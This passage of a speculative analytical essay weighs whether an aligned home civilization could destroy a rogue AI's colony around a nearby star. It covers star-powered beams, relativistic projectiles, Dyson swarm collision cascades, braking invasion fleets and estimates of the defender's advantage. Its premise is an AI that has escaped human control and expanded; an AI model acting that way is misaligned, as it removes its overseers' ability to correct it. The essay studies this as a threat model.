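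Searching the area with narrow shots would be slow, because covering a disk 630,000 kilometers in radius takes about 400,000 spots, each 1,000 kilometers in radius. An attacker with enough power can instead widen the beam to cover everywhere the target could be. Millidge rejects this approach between galaxies because the beam would become too weak to do more than warm things. It works well between neighboring stars, at least for an attacker who can use the entire output of a star like the Sun.

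| Unseen change in speed | Possible drift in 20 years | Beam spread over that disk (Earth's sunlight = 1) | Temperature of a thin black sheet in the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meter per second | 630,000 km | 220,000 | 6,900 °C |
| 10 meters per second | 6.3 million km | 2,200 | 2,000 °C |
| 100 meters per second | 63 million km | 22 | 450 °C |
| 1 kilometer per second | 630 million km | 0.2 | −45 °C |

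To evade this beam, the target needs to change speed by something closer to a kilometer per second, rather than the one meter per second that would defeat any narrow beam. A single craft can manage this. With an exhaust speed of 30 kilometers per second, it would use up about 3% of its mass every twenty years.

### What a star's whole output would do to a swarm

A Dyson swarm can't protect itself by wandering, because its collectors have to stay near the star. If the attacking star is as bright as the colony's, a beam carrying its whole output and just wide enough to cover the swarm adds four times the light that the collectors already receive, whatever the size of the swarm. For example, the Sun's whole output spread over a disk 1 AU in radius is about four times as intense as sunlight at Earth. If the attacking star is brighter or dimmer than the colony's, the figure changes in proportion.

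A beam carrying the full output of a star like the Sun would damage a colony around a similar star, but not necessarily destroy it. A thin black collector at Earth's distance, losing heat from both faces, would warm from about 58 °C to 222 °C. Its metal would survive, but most silicon electronics would not. The combined output of twenty Suns would heat the collector to about 720 °C, which is hot enough to melt aluminum but far below the melting point of iron. Acquiring twenty such stars would take a long time because most of the Sun's neighbors are dim. Sirius is 25 times as bright as the Sun, so it would be more useful to the aligned side than all twenty.

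A colony around a dim star is much more exposed. A beam with the Sun's full output, aimed at a swarm around Proxima Centauri, would add about 2,500 times the light that the collectors normally receive. Collectors that normally get as much light as Earth does would heat up to more than 2,000 °C, which is hot enough to melt iron.

The colony could defend itself by turning its collectors edge-on to the beam once it arrived, since it would then know exactly where the beam was coming from. This would often turn them partly away from the star and reduce the colony's power for as long as the attack lasted. The collectors could also carry a coating that reflects the laser's color, although the attacker might change the color. In a dense swarm, collectors on the near side would shade those on the far side until their orbits brought them around. If they orbited their star at Earth's distance from the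 Sun, the attacker would have to keep firing for about six months to reach them all.

The beam's light would also push the collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg expected to build them from a film about a micrometer thick. An iron sheet that thin, not counting its frame, would change speed by about 200 meters per second every day under light four times as intense as sunlight at Earth. The beam would disturb each collector's orbit differently because it would hit each one at a different point in its orbit, and this could be more dangerous than the heat.

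Once a swarm's orbits start to cross, collisions can quickly destroy it. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) models a swarm whose parts have lost their guidance. Two collectors collide at many kilometers per second and throw out small fragments, which gouge larger pieces out of other collectors. Some of those pieces are big enough to shatter a collector, which produces more fragments. In a full swarm at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, with completely scrambled orbits, an average collector would go about two months before colliding with another, but the fragments would destroy the swarm in a little over two days. Around a red dwarf somewhat dimmer than Proxima, where everything orbits closer in and faster, this would take about ten minutes.

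These times assume that the orbits are already fully scrambled. Lacki suggests that a careful builder would put collectors in circular belts, each tilted slightly more than the last, so that neighbors move in nearly the same direction and early collisions are gentle. Planets and companion stars might take millions of years to make the belts cross. A more crowded arrangement, in which collectors cross one another's paths by passing through gaps, needs constantly working thrusters and navigation. An attacker therefore has to disable the guidance and disturb the orbits, and a beam that damages electronics while pushing on thin film may do both. No one has modeled that combination. I expect a colony with most of its control systems intact to recover from a short attack.

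A swarm ground into fine enough dust would leave survivors less metal to reuse than an ordinary wreck would. According to *Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026), a star like the Sun can blow the smallest grains, about a micrometer across, out of the system. A star as dim as Proxima could not clear its dust so easily.

### Projectiles near the speed of light

A relativistic projectile is a mass fired at a large fraction of the speed of light, which destroys its target by impact alone. At 90% of light speed, each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10^17 joules, equal to 28 million tons of TNT. The critique uses the classical formula for kinetic energy, half the mass times the speed squared, which at this speed gives less than a third of the true figure.

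Technology not far beyond today's could launch very small projectiles at other stars. *Interstellar communication. X. The colors of optical SETI* (2018) describes a proposed laser, a kilometer wide and with a power of 100 billion watts, that could push one gram to 20% of light speed within minutes. The gram would hit with the energy of about 440 tons of TNT. It would do little damage to a collector, because a film a micrometer thick would absorb very little of that energy and be left with a small hole. Projectiles are best used against solid targets, such as factories, shipyards and the asteroids that hold them.

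Unlike a beam, a projectile can detect its target and correct its course in flight. If it detects the target from a light-year away, it can correct for a drift of 630,000 kilometers by changing its sideways speed by only about 18 meters per second. At a distance of one light-day, the same correction requires a change of 6.6 kilometers per second.

The price of steering is warning. If the defender sees the launch at a distance d, the time between that sight and the impact is

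warning = d × (1/v − 1/c)

where v is the projectile's speed and c is the speed of light. If the first sight comes when the projectile is already close, the same formula applies with the shorter distance.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy per kilogram (million tons of TNT) | Warning, launch seen from 10 light-years | Warning, first seen at one light-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 10 years | 1 hour |
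| 90% | 28 | 13 months | 400 seconds |
| 99% | 130 | 37 days | 36 seconds |
| 99.9% | 460 | 3.7 days | 3.6 seconds |

The critique gives the defender 4,000 seconds to respond to a projectile one light-hour away and moving at 90% of light speed. The projectile takes that long to arrive, but its light takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defender, which leaves only 400 seconds of warning. A laser fired at first sight takes 190 of those seconds to meet the projectile, so the push has about 210 seconds to carry it off course.

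Warning time shrinks further at extreme speeds, but reaching them takes a lot of energy. Kurzgesagt's aliens fire a thousand 300-kilogram missiles that arrive only about five seconds after the light from the end of their acceleration, though the glow of their engines gives a few days' notice. The notes estimate that making the antimatter fuel takes 102 days, but they count the fuel for only one kilogram of each missile. The correct figure is about 84 years, with 1% of a star's output devoted to the task.

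### Can the colony push a projectile aside?

In the critique's example, the defender must deflect a million-tonne projectile enough to make it miss its target by 100 kilometers. Over 4,000 seconds, that takes a sideways speed of 25 meters per second. The author estimates the energy needed at about 10^20 joules and concludes that deflection takes a substantial amount of energy.

With only 210 seconds left, the projectile needs a sideways speed of about 475 meters per second, so the push must be nineteen times stronger. But the critique's energy estimate is much too high for the method it describes, in which a laser boils the surface and the escaping vapor acts as a rocket. The estimate is close to what light pressure alone would require. If the vapor leaves at five kilometers per second, even the stronger push takes only about 3 × 10^15 joules before losses, while the projectile carries more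 than 10^26 joules.

Millidge's basic point therefore holds that pushing a large projectile aside takes far less energy than launching it, provided the defender sees it in time and has lasers off to the side of its path. A laser directly in front mostly pushes the projectile backward. A swarm spread over hundreds of millions of kilometers has plenty of suitable positions for lasers, but a colony on a single asteroid does not.

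Small projectiles make defense much harder. A one-kilogram iron ball is about six centimeters across, but a laser with a one-kilometer aperture can't focus more tightly than about 70 meters in radius at the meeting point, so nearly all of its light misses. The defender might use 10^13 joules on each ball, which is still thousands of times less than the attacker used, but it must find every ball within minutes and predict its position to within the width of a football field. A large projectile that splits into thousands of small ones shortly before arrival would be a sensible way to overload the defense.

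Whether the colony sees incoming projectiles depends partly on the gas between the stars. Even where there is only one atom in every ten cubic centimeters, a thick projectile at 90% of light speed absorbs about 12 kilowatts of heat per square meter of its nose, more than sunlight would supply at Mercury's distance. This heat makes the projectile glow, and its motion makes the glow bluer and brighter for anyone ahead of it. A small ball is harder to spot because much of the gas passes through without heating it. To get a full day's warning, the colony would have to detect either kind at nine light-days, far beyond where most planets orbit.

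A screen of dust could help protect the colony. Halley's Comet, ground into grains weighing a billionth of a gram, would supply about one grain for every 14 square centimeters of a sphere 1 AU in radius. A projectile hitting a grain at 90% of light speed would release as much energy as 28 grams of TNT. These impacts would blind the projectile's sensors and might break up a small projectile, but a heavy slug would keep going. The pieces of a broken projectile would also keep going, so the screen has to be far enough out for them to spread apart before they reach the colony.

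The aligned side can time its projectiles and beam to arrive together, so that the beam strikes the telescopes and lasers that would otherwise stop the projectiles. From ten light-years away, projectiles travelling at 90% of light speed must leave about thirteen months before the beam. Millidge proposes the same sequence for galaxies, where the projectiles would have to leave hundreds of thousands of years earlier.

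### The case for a surprise attack

In *Colder Wars*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that attackers in space have such a large advantage that preemptive strikes are nearly certain. Branwen compares the situation to the early nuclear age. An attack can come from any direction and destroy everything it hits, the victim can't stop it, and there may be no time to respond. The weapon is an asteroid or small moon, accelerated to a large fraction of light speed and fitted with motors to correct its course. Covering it in soot would make it hard to see. Breaking it up with a bomb would not help, because the fragments would still add up to a billion tons of ice moving at half the speed of light.

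Branwen also argues that an asteroid can counter defensive lasers by carrying its own lasers, buried in rock, and using its bulk to absorb heat. The attack succeeds if the asteroid lasts until impact, even if it loses every exchange with the planet's defenses.

The threat of revenge would not prevent a strike either. Nuclear deterrence works because the victim can trace a bomb to its maker. An attacker in space could throw a comet taken from the victim's own outer system or from a third party's, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong star.

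Some of this is wrong or impractical. Accelerating a billion tons to half the speed of light would take the Sun's entire output for about 36 seconds, ignoring losses. Accelerating Triton, the moon of Neptune that Branwen gives as an example of a large outer solar system body, to the same speed would take about 25,000 years of that output. Soot can't hide the heat produced by a projectile's collisions with interstellar gas. Shattering an asteroid minutes before impact is pointless, but doing it a month before can work. If the pieces separate at one kilometer per second, they will be spread over more than two million kilometers when they arrive, and most will miss the planet.

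Branwen also concedes that telescopes and a massive laser would beat any plausible fleet of spaceships. The weakest step in the essay's argument is the assumption that the same defenses would not stop a guided asteroid, which Branwen acknowledges is uncertain.

The argument about anonymity is weak here because a rogue AI around another star has one obvious enemy, and it could prepare to retaliate against that enemy without waiting for proof.

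Both sides still have an incentive to shoot first. Earth is a far easier target than a swarm, since anyone can predict its orbit for centuries. To hit Earth with four times its normal sunlight from ten light-years away, the colony would need about 7 × 10^17 watts in the beam, less than two billionths of the Sun's output. On Lubin's assumptions, this would take an array about 31,000 kilometers on a side. A colony around a Sun-like star could supply that much power about 29 doublings before saturation. The aligned side would be wise to assume that any colony old enough to be worth bombarding might already have fired.

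Nobody can recall a beam after firing it. Science-fiction writers call a beam powered by a whole star a Nicoll-Dyson beam, after James Nicoll, who suggested it. *Nicoll-Dyson Beams*, an entry in the online fictional encyclopedia Orion's Arm, notes that the two sides may have made peace while the beam is still on its way. A projectile can be called off for a while, because a radio signal can overtake it. If it travels ten light-years at 90% of light speed, the civilization that launched it has the first thirteen months of the flight to send an order to turn aside.

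### How the colony's layout changes the answer

A colony is most vulnerable when it is young, but it is also hardest to find then. It has few lasers and telescopes, and a single hit would destroy most of what it has built at any one site. An attacker ten light-years away sees the colony as it was ten years earlier, and the attacker's beam takes another ten years to arrive. If the colony doubles every year, it will grow a millionfold in that time, and the factory the attacker saw may have spread to a hundred asteroids. At Proxima the growth would be about 340-fold, which is much easier to plan for.

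The main advantage of attacking early from a distance is speed. In the earlier race to Proxima, with industry doubling once a year, the aligned fleet arrives in year 58. Home finishes its swarm in about year 44, so a beam with the Sun's full output could reach the colony in year 48, when the colony would be about a thousandth of the size it would be when the fleet arrived. Home would have enough power for the 2,800-kilometer array by about year eight, before the probe landed.

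Beams are less effective against underground targets, since heat takes about a year to travel five or six meters into solid rock. Projectiles work better against buried factories, and they can select their targets on the way. A tonne of one-kilogram projectiles at 90% of light speed carries about as much energy as humanity now uses in two months. If the aligned side knows roughly where to look, it could probably cripple a young colony this way. But it couldn't be sure it had hit every site, and any it missed would be growing again before anyone at home saw the results.

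Millidge seems right about predictable targets in the case of a finished swarm in fixed orbits, and distance no longer protects it. The attacker knows where the swarm is and can cover all of it, so it doesn't need to track individual collectors. If the swarm surrounds a star as bright as the Sun, success depends on whether four times the usual light is enough to wreck the collectors' guidance and start Lacki's cascade, which is plausible but unproven. If the swarm surrounds a red dwarf, the Sun's output would melt it. Projectiles would do less damage, because a working swarm is an excellent platform for lasers that push them aside.

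Mobile habitats scattered through the outer system would be harder to destroy. A beam carrying the Sun's whole output, spread over a disk 100 AU in radius, would deliver a harmless half a watt per square meter. Each habitat can dodge a narrower beam by occasionally changing speed. The critique objects that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. That is true of their total heat, but each habitat is a faint source, and its heat shows only where it was ten years ago. Projectiles could still chase the habitats one at a time, but destroying most of them from another star would probably take far more resources than the colony uses to move them.

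However, the rogue AI can't start out with scattered, distant habitats. At 30 AU, sunlight is 900 times weaker than at Earth, so these habitats need fusion power and a large supply of fuel, which the defenders Millidge describes get by lifting hydrogen out of their stars. To grow quickly, the colony has to stay close to its star and build solar collectors. It would be vulnerable to bombardment for much of that time, and becoming safer sooner would slow its growth.

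## Could an invading force defeat the colony on its own ground?

Bombardment can break a swarm, but to occupy the colony's star and search the wreckage for survivors, the aligned side needs machines that arrive and stay. A ship moving at half the speed of light would cross a planetary system as wide as Neptune's orbit in about 17 hours, so it has to slow down first. Slowing down can take more resources than any other part of the trip.

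### The cost of stopping

Home can launch its ships with lasers or long electromagnetic guns, so they need no fuel to get up to speed. Nobody friendly will be waiting at the other end with the same equipment. A ship that brakes with a rocket has to carry its fuel the whole way, and much of that fuel goes into slowing down the rest of the fuel. The relativistic rocket equation gives the ship's mass before braking divided by its mass afterward:

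mass ratio = ((1 + v) / (1 − v))^(1 / 2u)

Here v is the cruising speed and u is the speed of the exhaust, both as fractions of light speed. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.1, the fraction equals 3 and the exponent equals 5, so the mass ratio is 243. To stop one tonne, the ship has to bring 242 tonnes of fuel.

| Cruising speed (share of light speed) | Mass ratio, exhaust at 5% | Mass ratio, exhaust at 10% | Mass ratio, exhaust at 30% |
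|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 58 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 59,000 | 243 | 6.2 |
| 80% | 3.5 billion | 59,000 | 39 |

An exhaust speed of 10% of light speed is close to the limit for fusion. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7% of its mass into energy, and an engine that wasted none of that energy would have an exhaust speed of about 12%. Reaching 30% would probably take antimatter.

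Wiblin says in *War in space* that slowing down takes basically the same amount of equipment again as speeding up. For rockets this is far too optimistic, because the second burn multiplies the starting mass instead of adding to it. A ship that used rockets both to speed up and to slow down would start with 59,000 tonnes for every tonne it delivered.

Even with a launcher at home, bringing one tonne to rest near another star requires getting 243 tonnes up to half the speed of light, which takes at least 3.4 × 10^21 joules. That is more than five years of humanity's present energy use, but the Sun emits as much in nine microseconds. An invasion at this speed is therefore infeasible until the home civilization has at least part of a Dyson swarm, which could readily supply the energy.

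A fleet that cruises at 20% of light speed needs about 240 times less energy per tonne delivered than one at 50%, so home could send about 240 times as much mass with the same energy. But the slower fleet would arrive about 13 years later at Proxima, or about 36 years later at Tau Ceti. It is the better choice only if the colony grows less than 240-fold during the delay, which means a doubling time longer than about 1.6 years at Proxima or about 4.5 years at Tau Ceti. A plausible colony doubles faster than that, so the smaller, faster fleet is the better choice until the swarm is finished.

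### Braking without a rocket

A ship can save fuel by pushing against something outside itself, such as the thin gas between the stars. A magnetic sail is a superconducting loop whose field turns back the charged hydrogen in its path, and each particle takes away a little of the ship's momentum. The gas in the Sun's neighborhood has only about one such particle per ten cubic centimeters, so the loop has to be enormous.

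Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, analyzes a trip to Proxima at 10% of light speed. The magnetic sail is a loop 1,600 kilometers in radius and makes up half the ship's weight of about 1,500 tons. The voyage takes 58 years, including about 19 years of braking. A craft traveling at a three-hundredth of light speed could weigh only 1.5 tons, but it would take about 12,000 years to reach Trappist-1, a star 40 light-years away.

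Gros calls the faster ship's weight daunting, and it is for a science probe, but it would hardly be a problem for a civilization with a swarm. By Gros's formulas, the loop makes up a smaller share of a larger ship's weight. Doubling the loop's radius lets it sweep up four times as much gas and stop four times the mass, but only doubles the loop's weight. A loop ten times as wide as the one for Proxima could stop 150,000 tons and would make up only 5% of that weight. If we extend the formulas to half light speed, well beyond the range Gros built them for, the smallest workable ship weighs about 38,000 tons, has a loop wider than Earth, and brakes for about four years.

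It is unclear whether real hardware could do this. *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019) expresses confidence that slow craft can stop at another star, but doubt that fast ones can with any technique. Magnetic sails also produce less drag as they slow, and *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) finds that they take a long time to reach orbital speeds, between 10 and 100 kilometers per second. A fusion rocket could finish the braking, and from 100 kilometers per second it would burn only about 0.3% of the ship's mass.

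Starlight can also slow an arriving craft without fuel. *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at α Centauri* (Heller and Hippke, 2017) simulates a sail about as thin as graphene, 316 meters on a side and carrying ten grams. The sail passes close to Alpha Centauri A, then B, using their light and gravity to slow down, and settles into orbit around Proxima. It can shed at most 4.6% of light speed this way, so the trip to Alpha Centauri takes about 95 years and the last leg to Proxima another 46. *Optimized trajectories to the nearest stars using lightweight high-velocity photon sails* (2017) finds quicker routes and applies the method to stars up to 300 light-years away.

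The rogue's probe could brake this way, but the fleet that follows it probably couldn't. The sail has to pass about five stellar radii from Alpha Centauri A, so the fleet would have to fly through the middle of the enemy's swarm. A finished swarm would also absorb most of the starlight before it reached a sail outside.

Home could slow the ship with a laser. Near the end of the voyage, the ship would release a large mirror. The beam from home would push the mirror ahead and bounce off it onto the front of the ship. The ship would need no fuel to brake, but home would have to fire the beam years in advance, so the ship would have to be in an agreed place at an agreed time. It would have little freedom to dodge, and the colony could ruin the maneuver by damaging the mirror.

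### Arriving with the engines on

An invading ship's exhaust points away from the colony while the ship accelerates, but braking turns it toward the colony, which could alert the defender. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, considers this the second great weakness of invasion fleets, after their cost. A fleet travelling between galaxies would need to brake for thousands of years, and the defender could spend all that time preparing.

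Between neighboring stars, the warning is much shorter. A fleet that brakes from half light speed over one year starts braking a quarter of a light-year away, and the light from its engines reaches the colony nine months before the fleet. If the fleet brakes in a month, the warning drops to about three weeks, but the ships have to withstand nearly six times Earth's gravity.

Hiding the braking burn looks impossible. To land a thousand tonnes after a year of braking, the engines must average about 3.4 × 10^15 watts, some 180 times humanity's power use. Even if only a hundredth of this came out as light, a telescope like Hubble at the colony could see the burn from its start. The colony would also know which part of the sky to watch.

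A magnetic sail also heats the gas it passes through, and Millidge expects that glow to reveal the ship too. The glow would be fainter, because Gros's ship to Proxima sheds about a trillion watts on average, much of it as fast-moving protons that give off little light. But it does so for 19 years, which gives defenders a long time to detect it.

The ships are also easy to damage while they brake. Each one has to start an industry and fight a war after it lands, so damage that would hardly affect a projectile, which is only a lump of metal, could cripple it.

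### Sending seeds instead of an army

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart, mining and processing use about 90 megajoules per kilogram. At that rate, the aligned side uses about 40 billion times as much energy to deliver a tonne of metal by fusion rocket at half light speed as the colony uses to mine and process a tonne. Even if braking took no energy, the ratio would be about 150 million. Finished weapons take far more energy to make than refined metal, but both sides need that extra energy.

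An invading army could not outweigh a finished colony. Even with no losses and no energy spent on braking, the Sun's whole output for a year could send only about 9 × 10^14 tonnes to another star at half the speed of light, which is less than three millionths of the mass of Mercury.

Millidge's invaders are therefore small self-replicating probes. They slip through gaps in the defender's damaged sensor network, settle somewhere out of the way and use wreckage as raw material. They report what they see, spread to other weak spots and eventually build beam weapons. In a war between galaxies, firing from close range cuts the delay in aiming from millions of years to hundreds or thousands. Inside one planetary system the delay falls to minutes or hours, so a collector can't dodge a beam from a nearby asteroid as it could one from another star.

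A seed is at a disadvantage because it starts small. If a one-tonne seed faces a million-tonne colony and both double at the same rate, the seed will still be a million times smaller ten years after it lands. It survives only if the colony fails to notice it or is too badly damaged to respond. That is why Wiblin says invasion fleets could matter only late in a war, after beams and projectiles have done most of the damage.

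Against a very young colony, the invasion might come before the bombardment. A fleet that outweighs everything the rogue has built can attack immediately and look for the sites that bombardment would miss.

### What a young colony has going for it

A defender at home has energy and raw material nearby, and current knowledge of the battlefield. It can repair its losses and has had time to prepare its positions. A finished swarm has all of this, but a colony only a few years old has much less.

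Suppose a colony around a star like the Sun starts at one tonne and doubles in mass every year. Suppose also, generously, that all its mass is collectors of the weight Armstrong and Sandberg allow, and that it turns all its power into light from a laser a kilometer wide. The last column shows what the laser could do to a ship as far away as Earth is from the Sun.

| Age of colony | Mass | Power | Light on the ship (watts per square meter) |
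|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 32 tonnes | 4 megawatts | 35 |
| 10 years | 1,000 tonnes | 120 megawatts | 1,100 |
| 15 years | 33,000 tonnes | 3.7 gigawatts | 35,000 |
| 20 years | 1 million tonnes | 120 gigawatts | 1.1 million |

At five years old, the colony has about as much power as one large wind turbine, and its laser is harmless at this range. At ten years, the laser shines on the ship a little less brightly than the Sun shines on Earth. At twenty, the laser can melt most metals. A colony that doubled every month would reach the bottom row in 20 months.

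Raw material gives a young colony little advantage, because the asteroids are all still there and an invader can use them as easily as the colony can. Later, the colony will have taken whatever is easiest to reach. A young colony also has little advantage in information, because the fleet gets a live view of the system when it arrives and the colony has few outposts to give it a better one.

The colony keeps its advantage in repair only while some of its repair facilities survive, and a 32-tonne colony on two asteroids could lose everything within hours. A fleet ten light-years from home would wait thirty years for replacements, ten for its request to arrive and twenty for ships to come at half light speed. Between stars, the gap in resupply times is smaller than in Millidge's scenario, where invaders wait millions of years and the defender waits decades or centuries, but the colony can still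 move material around its own system in months.

A probe that lands on an asteroid can dig in during its first weeks, before it has had time to build dust screens, spare factories or networks of lasers. A few meters of rock would protect it from most of what a small fleet could fire. However, its solar collectors have to stay outside, and without them the buried factory can't grow.

### Estimates of the defender's advantage

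Several people have given numerical estimates of the defender's advantage, all based on judgment rather than a model of a war.

Jordan Stone estimates that in a conflict between two stars with Dyson swarms, the attacker must use about 5 times as many resources as the defender, and thinks the ratio could plausibly be 20 to 1. At 5 to 1, an attacker using its entire swarm ties up only a fifth of the output of a defender with an equal star.

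Stone argues that debris around the system gives early warning, and that the defender can respond in real time with nearby resources. An attacker a hundred light-years away doesn't know what defenses its weapons will meet, and won't learn whether they worked until a century after they hit, so it has to send more weapons than it may need. Replacing broken collectors probably takes fewer resources than breaking them from another star. An attacker who wants the star must also hold it. The defender may have ships waiting outside the system to come back and rebuild, so the attacker would need to send more ships than the defender could possibly have.

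The last argument seems the strongest, and the figures above for shipping a tonne of metal support it. The argument about debris is weaker, because a laser's flash on the outer dust reaches the colony no sooner than the beam itself does. The dust therefore gives warning only for as long as the beam takes to burn through it. The uncertainty Stone describes at a hundred light-years is also much smaller at ten. Finally, the estimate assumes that the defender already has a swarm, and Stone favors the attacker before that stage.

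The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more skeptical that war in space favors the defender. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), he is surprised by how many people say they are confident that it does. He worries about "locusts", beings that value growth and resources for their own sake. If defenders don't have the advantage in space, peaceful civilizations may have to join an arms race against opponents who enjoy building weapons.

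A commenter on the talk gave a probability of perhaps 80% that defense is dominant in most respects, meaning that whoever reaches some resources first can easily keep them from others. The commenter reasons that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so the first owner can devote a small share of its resources to defense and be fairly safe unless an attacker devotes far more.

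The definition leaves out attacks that destroy the resources being fought over, such as vacuum decay, which the same commenter thinks is about 40% likely to be possible. So someone could accept the 80% figure and still expect the aligned side to be able to ruin the colony. The figure also applies to resources that somebody has had time to fortify, and a rogue AI with a five-year lead may not have fortified its colony.

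The commenter also raises the serious objection that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets because they can't change course quickly enough to avoid being hit. A defender then has to choose between the best power source and the safest one, and any output it gives up for safety counts as part of its spending on defense. Suppose, for illustration, that spreading out and staying mobile reduces a colony's output by 30%. At Stone's 5 to 1, fighting off an equal star would take another 20% of the original output, for a total of half, and the real ratio would be 2 to 1. At 20 to 1, it would take another 5%, and the real ratio would be about 3 to 1. If the objection is right, the choice between Stone's figures makes little difference.

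Millidge's estimate for neighboring stars is closer to these lower numbers. Beams are much more dangerous when the targeting information is only years old, and projectiles are harder to stop because they give less warning and there is more clutter inside a galaxy than at its edge. Millidge still gives the defender a small advantage, but it depends on dispersal and constant movement, so it is doubtful that a young colony tied to its solar collectors would have it.

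### Does fighting in Earth orbit tell us anything?

Military writers disagree about whether space favors attack. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that it does. On Earth, a defender benefits from nearby supply bases, concealment and fortified positions. Kleitz argues that space is too remote and too transparent for any of these to help much, and that an attack there is also less likely to weaken as it goes on. Kleitz therefore concludes that the best defense is an immediate counterattack.

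The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* takes the opposite view, drawing on the same theorist, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. It argues that defense is the stronger form of war in space if the defender prepares with hardened and maneuverable satellites, spare capacity and good warning, but acknowledges that the satellites now in orbit don't meet that standard. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are already shifting the balance toward defense.

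Most of Kleitz's argument favors the colony when applied to another star. Satellites are vulnerable partly because their factories and launch pads are on the ground, far from the fight. The colony's factories are right beside its weapons, while the attacker has a long supply line. Asteroids also provide some of the concealment and fortification that orbit lacks. Space is just as transparent around another star, but that is at least as bad for a fleet with its engines burning as for the colony.

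The need for preparation and the idea of high ground carry over too, and both count against a young colony. The Space Review cites the strategist Everett Dolman, who argues that an object farther out of a planet's gravity has the advantage over one deeper in. An invading fleet would arrive on the high ground, far from the star. A rock dropped from Jupiter's distance falls to Earth's distance from the Sun in about two years, arriving at nearly 38 kilometers per second. From Neptune's distance the fall takes close to thirty years, so a fleet bombarding a growing colony this way would have to give its rocks a strong push.

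The answer may differ from one part of space to another. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg calls Earth orbit a terrible place to defend because everything is close together and moving fast. Spreading out makes people safer, and defense has the advantage on the largest scales. But as travel between stars improves, each star system may become easy to reach while staying too small for rival powers to share safely. A dense swarm, like Earth orbit, is crowded with fragile objects moving at high speed, so an invader who got among them could do a great deal of damage before the colony destroyed it.

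### How many stars would the attacker need?

If the colony puts all its output into defense, an attacker that also commits all its output needs five equal stars if attacking takes five times the resources of defending, and twenty if it takes twenty times. An attacker willing to commit only a quarter of its output needs four times as many stars.

It makes more sense to measure the stars' combined light in Suns than to count the stars. About fifty stars lie within 15 light-years of the Sun, but most are red dwarfs, and twenty typical ones would give less light than the Sun does alone. All the stars in that volume, including the Sun, together shine about as brightly as 37 Suns, and more than two thirds of that light comes from Sirius.

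| Colony around | Output needed at 5 to 1 (Suns) | Output needed at 20 to 1 (Suns) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| Tau Ceti | 2.5 | 10 |
| A star like the Sun | 5 | 20 |
| Alpha Centauri A and B | 10 | 40 |
| Sirius | 125 | 500 |

A civilization with a full swarm around the Sun could overwhelm a finished colony at Proxima at either ratio. It would fall short against a colony at Tau Ceti, but adding Sirius would give it more than enough power. If the colony held Alpha Centauri A and B and the ratio were 20 to 1, all the other stars within 15 light-years combined would not be enough to defeat it. Even at 5 to 1, a finished colony at Sirius could withstand all its neighbors combined. However, nobody has found a planet at Sirius, so a rogue AI might lack the material to build a full swarm there.

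These figures are for finished colonies. A colony that captures a thousandth of a Sun-like star's light has only a thousandth of the output to defend itself with, so the attacker needs 0.5% of the Sun's output at 5 to 1, or 2% at 20 to 1. Stone's two ratios differ by a factor of four, which is how much a colony grows in two doublings. If the colony doubles once a year, arriving two years earlier reduces the output the attacker needs by as much as if the ratio were 5 to 1 instead of 20 to 1.

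### What better technology would change

Millidge assumes that both sides have invented everything useful. A rogue colony and its pursuers would probably still be inventing, and the side with better designs might overcome a bad ratio.

Better engines let the attacker deliver more payload for the same launch mass. Raising the exhaust speed from 10% to 30% of light speed multiplies the payload delivered at half light speed by about 39, which offsets about five doublings of the colony. The ships' speed can't increase by a comparable factor, because they already travel at a large fraction of light speed.

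Better weapons don't easily make up for smaller numbers. In Frederick Lanchester's standard model of a battle where every unit can fire at every other, a side's strength is the quality of its weapons times the square of its number of units. A fleet outnumbered ten to one therefore needs weapons a hundred times as effective just to draw. Real battles don't follow the model closely, but it is a reason to avoid sending a small elite force against a large colony or landing a large force piece by piece.

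Faster replication could make the largest difference. Suppose the fleet lands with a thousandth of the colony's industry and doubles its own every eight months, while the colony doubles every twelve. If the fleet finds enough free material and nobody destroys it, it catches up in 20 years. If it can double every month instead, it catches up in 11 months. But Binder's energy limit rules out doubling times much below ten days, so the fleet could grow at most about three times as fast as a colony that already doubles every month.

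The aligned civilization could also try to capture the colony by hacking, which needs no fleet. Millidge expects cyberwarfare to favor the defender in the long run, because cryptography strongly favors the defender when the two sides are equals. They may not be equals here, since the aligned civilization may have more computing power than a young colony, decades more research, and a copy of the rogue AI, left behind at home, to test for weaknesses. The colony could best protect itself by ignoring every signal from outside, but it would then get no help from copies of itself elsewhere.

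## How does the delay of light limit each side?

A commander running a war from another star gets old pictures of the enemy, sends orders that arrive late, and then waits years to learn whether an attack worked. The old pictures make attacks less accurate and hide the colony's recent growth and inventions. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, points out that by the time an attack arrives, the attacker's information is at least about twice as many years old as the distance in light-years, because light has to bring the picture and then the force has to make the trip. In Korhonen's example of two alien civilizations about 200 light-years apart, 400 years may be long enough for the victim's technology to overtake the attacker's. For the neighboring stars considered here, the delay is more like 10 to 25 years, which is still a long time if the colony doubles every year.

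The colony has far shorter delays within its own system than attackers have between stars. A message takes at most about 17 minutes to cross a swarm that orbits as far from its star as Earth does from the Sun. Attackers based at two stars on opposite sides of the colony might be 17 light-years apart, so a message between them would take roughly half a million times as long.

A projectile at 90% of light speed, first seen a light-hour away, gives the defense less than seven minutes' warning, but an order from the far side of the swarm could take 17 minutes to arrive. The nearest lasers therefore have to act on their own. Spreading out for safety lengthens the delay, and a message between habitats 100 AU apart would take 14 hours one way. Millidge notes that densely packed computers can form faster and more powerful minds, because signals between their parts have less far to travel, but they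 are also easier to destroy from a distance.

### A strike from three stars

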